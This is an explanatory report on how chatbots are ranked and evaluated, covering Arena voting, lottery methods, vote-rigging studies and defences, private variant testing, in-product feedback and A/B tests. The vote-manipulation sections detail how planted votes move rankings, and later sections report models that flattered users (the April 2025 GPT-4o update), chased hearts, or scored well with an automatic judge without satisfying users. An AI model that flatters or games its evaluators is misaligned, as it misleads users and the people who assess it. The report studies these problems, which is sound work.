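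In a second population, everyone's favourite is A, B or C, and everyone ranks F fourth. The researchers chose the individual rankings so that every pair of models gets the same 60–40 result as in the first population. The Bradley–Terry method therefore returns the same ranking for both, although the top three suits everyone in the second population and fails 40% of people in the first. Pairwise totals alone can't distinguish the two populations, so a site would have to look at several choices by the same person.

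Haghtalab and colleagues want rankings to have a property called local stability. For the top k models on a list, it requires that:

share of people who prefer some one excluded model to all k ≤ 1/k

In the first population, 40% of people prefer F to all of the top three. That is more than one third, so the ranking isn't stable. Moving F up to second or third place would make it stable.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated voters based on the Arena data. Each voter had a fixed ranking of the 20 models, similar to the ranking for one of the 20 prompt categories. When voters within a category had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. When their tastes varied widely, it passed in every case, because no large group shared a neglected favourite.

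One alternative method adds models one at a time. After each addition, it sets aside the voters the list already serves well and chooses the next model for the rest. Its rankings passed for every length of list. In one run, Grok 3 fell from third place to eighth. It hadn't ranked first in any category, so people who liked it often had a favourite already on the list.

This ranks the favorites of large minorities near the top, but a model's rank no longer shows how widely people like it. The method must also choose each voter's comparisons based on earlier answers, so it can't use existing votes. In one run, it needed 74,150 simulated voters, who typically made five comparisons each and sometimes as many as 45. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes each.

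The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulation results. It applies to a related method and, at best, limits the dissatisfied share to about 64/k instead of 1/k, which is no limit at all for a list of 64 models or fewer. The simulation also assumes that a person's ranking never changes, but a real user may prefer one model for code and another for poetry.

### A lottery instead of a ranking

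Another method, called a maximal lottery, gives each model a probability instead of a rank. It sets the probabilities so that a model drawn from the lottery would win, on average, at least half the votes against any opponent. If one model beats every other model head to head, it gets a probability of 100%.

Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two language groups and three models. Among English speakers, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 80% to 20%. Among Spanish speakers, A beats B and B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A. The Spanish results form a cycle, so no ranking can match all three. In a cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here are the lotteries for different mixes of voters:

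| English speakers' share of votes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At 51% English, A narrowly beats C and gets all the probability. At 49%, C narrowly beats A, and A's probability falls by half. The Bradley–Terry scores would hardly change, and the ranking would still be A, B, C.

Maximal lotteries don't force cycles into a single order, but their results can change sharply after a small change in who votes. Another advantage is that adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability, whereas it can change a Bradley–Terry ranking. However, maximal lotteries don't produce a simple ordered list. A buyer who needs one chatbot may get odds instead of a recommendation, and models with a probability of zero aren't ranked against each other.

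Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, whose probabilities give the best worst-case result over a range of possible voter mixes. On Arena's votes, the ordinary maximal lottery put all of its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers protected four language groups as fully as possible, the robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the languages where the ordinary lottery did worst and lowered it modestly where it did best.

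A robust lottery protects only the groups that researchers define in advance. Khalaf and colleagues also tested their lottery on the HUMAINE votes and again improved the result for the worst-served groups. But they grouped those voters by ethnicity, while Petrova and colleagues had found that the voters differed more by age.

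## Can voters or developers distort a public ranking?

Anyone can vote on a public site, including people who barely read the answers and people who want a particular model to win. Developers can distort a ranking by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Careless voting, biased voting and selective publication affect the scores differently, so a defence against one may not work against another.

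Suppose a tenth of votes are careless and pick a winner at random. A model that wins 64% of careful votes then wins 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 50%, or 62.6%, of all votes, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 90. A lead of 400 points shrinks to about 330. Careless votes narrow the gaps between models' scores, but on average they don't change the order.

Planted votes raise the rating of the one model they favor. If a tenth of a model's votes come from people who always choose it, and it wins half of the rest, its win rate rises from 50% to 55% (0.9 × 50% + 10%). That raises its rating by about 35 points, enough to overtake any rival that leads by less than that.

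### What 10% of bad votes can do

Zhao and colleagues simulated both kinds of bad vote with about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. For three of the models, they replaced a share of the real votes with random ones and recalculated the ranking. They then did the same with votes that always favoured the chosen model.

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% planted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
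| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved two of the three models by five places, but in opposite directions. Llama-2-13B's rise was probably chance, because it had fallen two places when 5% of the votes were random. The three models averaged fewer than 2,000 votes each, and in the middle of a list, a difference of a few points can move a model several places. Planted votes raised all three models, with Llama-2-7B rising four places and Mistral-7B seven. The paper reports that Llama-2-13B rose nine places, but the ranks it gives differ by eleven.

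Nobody knows what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly. The real votes must already include some careless ones, so the simulation shows the effect of adding more. Since disagreement alone doesn't expose careless voters, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking people to explain their choices, which may make them think harder but would probably also reduce the number of votes.

### How many planted votes it takes

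Blind voting is the main protection against planted votes, because someone who wants to help a model must first know which answer it wrote. The protection is incomplete because models have recognisable styles. Two studies simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past Arena votes to test how much planted votes could distort the ranking.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, found that moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 planted votes, and moving it by four places rarely took more than 5,000. Models near the bottom needed only about 30% as many planted votes as those near the top, partly because they had fewer real votes. Most battles don't include the model an attacker wants to help, so casting those votes often required tens of thousands of prompts, which gives a site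 many chances to notice the attack.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, although their main simulations used 20,000, which raised models from the lower part of the list by about ten places. Because the Bradley–Terry method fits all scores together, votes on battles between other models can also change a model's rank, so a site can't protect a model by watching only its battles.

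These numbers depend on how close the neighbouring models' scores are. Removing two genuine votes once changed Arena's leader, so a few planted votes could have done the same. Arena's text ranking now has more than five times as many votes as the simulations used, which makes established models harder to move, but new models still start with few votes.

Arena had several defences before these studies and added others while working with the researchers on the first study. The table also includes a filter that Min and colleagues tested.

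| Defence | Use on Arena | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bot checks and daily vote limits | In place by 2024 | Zhao and colleagues got automated test votes past the bot checks |
| Discarding votes when an answer names its model | In place by 2024 | Style can still reveal the model |
| Comparing each voter's choices with the usual pattern | In place by 2024 | It catches crude attempts more easily than careful ones |
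| Requiring a login | Arena was adding this in early 2025 | People may vote differently, or not at all, if they have to log in |
| Discarding votes against a strong favourite | Tested only in simulation | Planted votes still gained six or seven places |

The last filter would also distort a ranking that no one had manipulated. In its strictest version, it discards a vote when a model with more than a 70% chance of winning loses. Such a model should still lose some battles, so removing those losses would make it look stronger than it is.

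The first study estimates that an attack would cost a few hundred dollars if there were no defences. It concludes that defences can make an attack much more expensive but can't rule it out, because a rich attacker could hire real people. In January 2025, Arena told the researchers that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, since Arena might not have noticed a successful attempt.

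### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can get an inflated score even if every voter is honest. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true value plus a chance error, and the standard error is the typical size of that error. Any one variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true value. The chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So about half the time, the published score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

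The published confidence interval doesn't account for selecting the best of several scores. An ordinary 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. For the best of ten independent scores, this happens 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

The next table converts the average overstatement into Arena points, assuming closely matched opponents. Each vote without a winner (36% of votes) counts as half a win for each side.

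| Equal variants tested | Overstatement in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20 points | 11 points |

New votes dilute the overstatement. If a site keeps 3,000 test votes and adds 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the overstatement remains. After 40,000 new votes, 7% remains, which is less than a point. Counting only votes cast after the release would eliminate it.

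Variants usually differ in quality, and then part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each has 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of ten will look about 17 points better than the average variant. About 14 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and fewer than 4 are luck. The real advantage remains as new votes come in, but only developers who can run such tests get it.

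### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies this and other advantages. They combined several sources covering two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers, including Singh and Nan, worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their experience submitting models. Arena answered most of the charges in a public reply.

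| Charge | Arena's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Only favoured developers could test many private variants | Any developer may do so if the site has capacity | Disputed, but Arena wrote the rule into its policy |
| Publishing the best variant inflates scores | The effect is small and fades with new votes | Size disputed; Arena now marks such scores as preliminary |
| Identical models received different scores | The difference was within the margin of error | Disputed |
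| Large companies' models appear in more battles | The site shows the best models more often to please visitors | Arena confirmed the practice and still allows it |
| Open models receive too little of the data | They account for 40.9% | Disputed |
| Arena retired many models without saying so | It would mark retired models | Conceded; Arena now publishes a list |
| Training on Arena data greatly improves results | The experiment didn't use Arena's voters | Disputed |

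Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena's main site. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate image ranking. They identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who had built them, so some attributions may be wrong. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. In that policy, LMSYS (2024) did say that it worked with open-source and commercial developers on "preview testing". But Arena promised to say explicitly in future that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording hadn't made this clear. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, but that count includes the variants Cohere submitted for the study.

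The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with different true scores and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place, but about 50 points from twenty in another. These figures can't both be right, because testing more variants should increase the gain. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the table above for equally good variants. Arena's figure is therefore a fair estimate of the gain from luck, but it leaves out the gain from choosing the variant that voters really do like best. Arena doesn't consider that second gain a distortion, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

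Singh and colleagues also submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a slightly larger gap than chance usually produces. The experiment confirms that a developer can gain several places by picking the better result, but two pairs of submissions are too few to show the typical gain.

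### Who gets the battles and the data

A developer whose models appear in more battles sees more of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the small company Reka. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Developers who run their own models for the site see every prompt sent to those models, while others could request only 20% of the data involving theirs. Private variants also bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

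The dispute over open models is largely about what counts as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code may not be. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with only public weights. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

Unequal sampling gives some models narrower margins of error, but it doesn't by itself put the wrong model ahead, because Arena reweights the votes. It also gives some developers more training data. To measure how much that data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama-3.1-8B.

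| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the paper's "112%" gain), while the score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. Arena is right that these results don't measure the effect on human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's ranking, but a high correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that a gain from training carries over to human votes.

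The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain is bad. A model trained on people's real requests may simply have become better at answering them, which a multiple-choice test would barely measure. LMArena has defended private testing and data sharing on these grounds, as a way to fit models to what millions of people prefer. This defence works only as far as those preferences are a good guide to the quality of answers. They can be a poor guide, since training on Arena votes made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

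Some of the advantage may come from repeated questions. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came in again word for word in January. Arena removes duplicates from the data it publishes, which helps explain why prompts never seem to repeat in the public collections.

Retiring models can also distort a ranking. By the researchers' count, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones. Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's old results still affect every model's score, even though visitors' questions change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four invented models, retiring one before the questions changed altered the order of the other three. But the researchers gave these models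 extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur without showing that it is large on Arena.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Arena's ranking included "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one Meta had released for anyone to download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. Arena also said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

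Nothing in Arena's statement suggests that anyone planted votes, and people may really have preferred the experimental model's answers. More votes or better protection against bots would not have fixed the problem, which was that a developer who downloaded Maverick because of its rank would have got a different model.

Under rules Arena updated in April 2026, a developer who wants a public score shortly before a release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. The developer must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

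The same rules still allow most of what Singh and colleagues wanted to end. They had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants could be tested at once, for example to three. Arena sets no fixed limit, shares private test results only with the developer, and lets developers withdraw a variant during testing. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. If Arena tested a model privately before its release, the score stays preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive. In its reply to the study, Arena had promised to wait for 2,000 new votes when a developer tested more than ten models at once. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

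### A business that ranks its customers

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualized revenue from these sales (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in January.

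Investors have put at least $450 million into Arena. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) also mentions a first round of $100 million in May 2025. In October 2026, Arena raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), quotes Arena as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that Arena is taking on that role.

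This is a conflict of interest, because Arena has a financial reason to keep large developers happy. It isn't evidence that anyone at Arena has changed a score. The private tests that Singh and colleagues counted took place months before the paid service began, so its revenue can't have caused them. But Arena already depended on developers then for early access to new models.

Arena also has a reason to be fair, since its evaluations would lose their value if people stopped trusting the ranking. Its customers compete with one another and would object if it favoured a rival. But they have no such reason to object to rules that suit all of them, like the right to test in private and keep bad results secret. Those rules harm small developers and readers of the ranking.

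Arena has published the program that calculates its scores and some of the votes, so outsiders can check part of its work. But according to Singh and colleagues, the published data leave out private battles and votes that Arena considers suspicious, so outsiders can't count the variants behind a score or search for planted votes that Arena removed. If Arena listed how many variants a developer had tested and how many of a model's votes came after its release, readers could estimate the effect of selection themselves.

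## Is feedback inside a product a better guide than votes on a test site?

Feedback inside a product comes from real tasks, often from people who have tried the answer, and a company gets it without recruiting anyone. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula at work soon finds out whether the formula is right. If it isn't, they lose time and may press the thumbs-down button under the answer. A visitor to a voting site can make up a question and pick the answer that looks better without using either one.

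The main problem with feedback inside a product is that few people give it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers in Google's internal code editor. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. Of all conversations, 2% had any rating, while Arena gets roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) reports that users of an Amazon chatbot rated fewer than 5% of its answers. In March they rated 212 of 6,616 answers, and 85% of those ratings were thumbs-down.

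A large company can make up for low response rates because it has more answers for users to rate. Distinguishing a 55% share of thumbs-up from a 50% share takes about 1,600 ratings per assistant, or about 260,000 answers per assistant at Cider Chat's response rate. But a larger sample doesn't help if the users who rate answers differ from those who don't.

### Same satisfaction, different scores

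Suppose two assistants each satisfy 80% of their users, and 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up. The assistants differ only in how often dissatisfied users press thumbs-down:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers that satisfied the user | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 80 |
| Dissatisfied users who press the button | 2% | 6% |
| Thumbs-down | 40 | 120 |
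| Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | 67% | 40% |

B's users may press the feedback button more often because they use B for work, where a mistake has worse consequences for them, or because B's button is easier to find. B would have to satisfy 92% of its users to match A's score.

The size of the error depends on k, the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to press the button than a satisfied one:

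odds that a user is satisfied = odds that a rating is thumbs-up × k

For A, the ratings give odds of two to one, and k is 2, so the true odds are four to one, or 80%. For B, the ratings give odds of two to three, and k is 6, so the true odds are also four to one. If k is the same for both assistants, both scores are too low, but the better assistant still gets the higher score.

A company can't work out k from the ratings alone, because it knows only the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and there are three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users. B's 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down would also fit an assistant that satisfies only 40% of its users, if satisfied and dissatisfied users both press the button 2% of the time.

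### Correcting for silent users

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to solve this by adding assumptions about how often people respond. They tested their method on a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored, and counted the 62.5% with high scores as satisfactory. They simulated the user feedback instead of collecting it from real users. In the simulation, satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of answers, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond.

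The raw share of thumbs-up was 26.2%. The corrected estimate was 54.8%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Similar statistical models without the assumptions about response rates missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points.

The test conditions favored the method. The researchers assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers, the exact middle of the range they had simulated and far above the rate at Cider Chat. When they simulated users who were equally likely to respond whether satisfied or not, the plain share was off by only 2.5 points, while the corrected share was off by 12.5.

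A company's own feedback does not supply all the necessary facts, although Morandi and Viswanathan also say that it does. The ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on the assistant's quality as well as on k. To measure k, the company would have to ask a random sample of users about the last answer they received and get most of them to reply. Even with good assumptions, a 34-point interval is too wide to rank two similar assistants.

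Zhao and colleagues at Amazon tried to fill in the missing ratings instead. A language model scored the chatbot's answers on six qualities, such as whether they stuck to their sources. The researchers used the answers that users had rated to learn how these scores related to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then predicted ratings for the rest. After the chatbot was updated, the actual ratings suggested users were happier overall, but the predicted ratings suggested they were less happy.

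The researchers trust the predictions more because they cover all kinds of users. But the predictions were learned from the same self-selected ratings, so they may have the same bias. The study also compared February with March, when the number of questions more than quadrupled, so the users may have changed as well as the chatbot.

### When people press the button

Whether users give feedback also depends on the task and the point in the conversation. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes Meta's development of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report a small study of live feedback. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. Suppose one chatbot answers at once and another asks a clarifying question first. If each gets one thumbs-up per conversation, the second gets half as many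 per message, even if its question led to a better answer.

Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The balance of positive and negative ratings varied between tasks, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a chatbot's average rating can rise because people start using it for different things. Nie and colleagues don't give the size of these effects, but they considered them serious enough not to train their chatbot directly on predicted thumbs ratings.

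*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the hearts that users of the Meta AI assistant can give its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. Hearts were more common on encouraging messages and at the end of conversations, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the assistant. They compared users' feedback on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week, allowing for differences such as how much they used the assistant that first day. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

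This is a correlation across users, and someone who already likes chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate. If a better model raised hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02% under the same relationship. Hearts may help identify enthusiastic users, but a model that gets more of them won't necessarily keep more people.

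### Complaints, repeats and rephrased requests

People who never press a rating button may still give feedback in their next message, such as "that's not what I asked." Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for positive or negative feeling in programmers' messages to Cider Chat. It found some in about 8% of them, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. Its labels matched those of two human readers in 75% of the cases they checked. Most of the feeling was negative, probably because people have to point out a mistake to get it fixed but don't need to say thank you.

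Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, looked for a wider range of signs in conversations with Yuanbao, a Chinese assistant made by Tencent. In 40,000 sessions, they found:

| Sign of dissatisfaction | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Replying too soon to have read the answer | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
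| Pressing "dislike" | 65 |

For every dislike, there were 250 other signs of possible dissatisfaction, but most of them are ambiguous. Someone who sends nearly the same request twice may be unhappy with the answer, or may want a second poem or another sentence translated. Hong and colleagues used a language model to check the cases their rules had picked out, but its results were still guesses about what the user meant.

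They then tested how well 26 language models could predict whether users had reacted well or badly to an answer, using 1,000 answers of each kind. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time, but it correctly identified 89% of the well-received answers and 62% of the badly received ones. All 26 models overestimated how often users had reacted well. A model that the researchers trained on about 17,000 pieces of real feedback correctly identified 72% of the badly received answers and was right 77.2% of the time overall.

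The most common fault in the badly received answers was being too long. They averaged 836 characters, compared with 748 for the well-received ones, whereas on voting sites such as Arena, longer answers usually win. This is a reason to doubt that people welcome longer answers in daily use as much as voters do. It doesn't prove that people's taste changes when they use a chatbot for themselves, because the answers in the two settings dealt with different requests.

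### Is this feedback too noisy to learn from?

Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from what users write. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations, one from Arena's site. They found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, and most of it was negative. Praise was rare, and it was sometimes misleading because some users praised a chatbot for answering a harmful request it should have refused.

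They then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. The researchers trained two small models on rewrites from each of two collections, which gave four comparisons. On MT-bench, whose questions are short, rewrites that used the complaint led to better scores than rewrites from scratch in three of the four comparisons. On WildBench, a set of longer requests from real users, they led to worse scores in all four.

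Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the language models that grade such tests are at fault. They asked two models to improve answers that real users had complained about, both with and without showing them the complaint. According to a language model that checked the results, the larger model solved the user's problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model's figures were 53% and 26%.

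The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with the complaint had solved the problem, and asked a language model to choose the better version without seeing the complaint. It chose the one that solved the problem in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If graders overlook such repairs, a model trained on complaints can improve without scoring higher.

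This explanation is plausible but unproven. When people checked the language model's verdicts on whether a problem in a real conversation had been solved, they agreed with it little more than chance (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) for errors that the researchers had planted in good answers. The larger model fixed 96% of these planted errors with a complaint and 86% without one, though a language model had written the complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that better grading would reverse the WildBench result.

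The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues also found that an automatic grader tended to prefer the rewrites made without the complaint, especially when it wasn't given the user's next message. Hong and colleagues' results also suggest that language models miss much of what bothers users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out positive feedback, so the warning about praise still stands. They also discarded about half of the complaints for reflecting one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan recipe made only after the first answer.

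Complaints are a good way to find out what a chatbot does wrong, but counting them is a less reliable way to compare two chatbots. People may ask for more changes when a chatbot handles changes well, and someone who gives up after one bad answer leaves no complaint.

### How a randomised test compares two models

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two models and compares what the two groups do. With enough users, the groups will be alike in their tasks, moods and feedback habits, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the models. If the company instead compares one model in February with another in March, the users' tasks, moods or habits may also have changed.

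Only the company that runs a product can randomly assign its users to different models. An outsider can't do this with the users of ChatGPT and Claude, so the two products' thumbs-up and thumbs-down scores are poor evidence about which model is better. A voting site can show both models to the same person. In-product feedback is therefore a better guide mainly for a company choosing between two versions of its own assistant.

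Thumbs and hearts don't measure quality, even in a randomised test, because a model can change how often satisfied people press the button. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's assistant to get more hearts, one lightly and one heavily, and compared them with a version without this training. Each version answered at least a million messages. A separate model, trained on experts' preferences, scored helpfulness.

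| Version | Hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on hearts | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| Light training | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Heavy training | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A company that looked only at hearts would have chosen the heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who was still writing.

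The smaller increase is also less certain than it looks. With a million messages per version, it is about 1,097 hearts against 1,000, which is barely statistically significant if every message is independent. But one person may send many messages. If each user sent five, with a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the increase would no longer be significant. The 28% increase would still be clearly significant.

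### What usage and retention can show

Companies also compare how much people use each model and how many come back (retention). These measures cover everyone in the test, including people who never press a feedback button. Nie and colleagues tested each new version of Meta's characters for seven days, usually with 10% of users on the new version and 10% on the old one. They measured breadth, meaning how regularly people used the chatbot, and depth, meaning how much people used it if they used it at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on their predecessors.

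The exception shows why live tests are worth running. An automatic judge trained on human preferences chose the twelfth version's replies over the old version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but in the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that the new version had learned to score well with the automatic judge without satisfying users, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

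Depth can also mislead, because it counts only people who used the chatbot, and the model can affect who uses it. Suppose 100 people in one group send ten messages each. In the other group, 100 similar people do the same, but the new version also attracts 20 occasional users who send two messages each. The average falls from 10 to 8.7, although nobody is using the chatbot less. Dividing each group's total messages by the number of people assigned to it avoids this problem.

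More use doesn't always mean more satisfaction. In Cider Chat, conversations with negative messages lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, presumably because the programmers had to keep asking for corrections. The maker of a companion chatbot may want long conversations, but a long conversation about a tax question may mean the chatbot failed to help.

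Retention is harder to inflate with needless questions, but it depends on much besides the quality of answers. People may return because their employer pays for the assistant or because they are used to it. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the sentiment of programmers' messages over four weeks and whether they used Cider Chat in the next four. Retention also isn't affected by mistakes that users never notice, and flattery can increase it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the adviser that took their side.

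### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage data all failed to prevent a bad release. OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

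OpenAI had changed several things at once, including adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward in training. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

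Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, and the results suggested that people liked the new version. Such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The side-by-side votes therefore gave no better warning of sycophancy than the other measures.

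Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the model because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

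The A/B test may have correctly measured what users liked at first. But OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up and then used thumbs as part of the test, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way. The same would be true of a model trained on votes and then tested with votes. A direct test of flattery, like the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues put to 11 models, would have been an independent check.

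OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. Those users would be volunteers, so their feedback would be self-selected too.

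## Which study designs give results that can be repeated?

A ranking is repeatable if a second study with new raters puts the models in much the same order. The most direct test is to run the whole study twice, as in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. In each run, about 250 Mechanical Turk workers talked to chatbots about subjects they chose. After at least ten messages, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with each of seven statements, such as that the conversation was interesting. The study compared five models, each with and without an invented personality, making ten chatbots in all.

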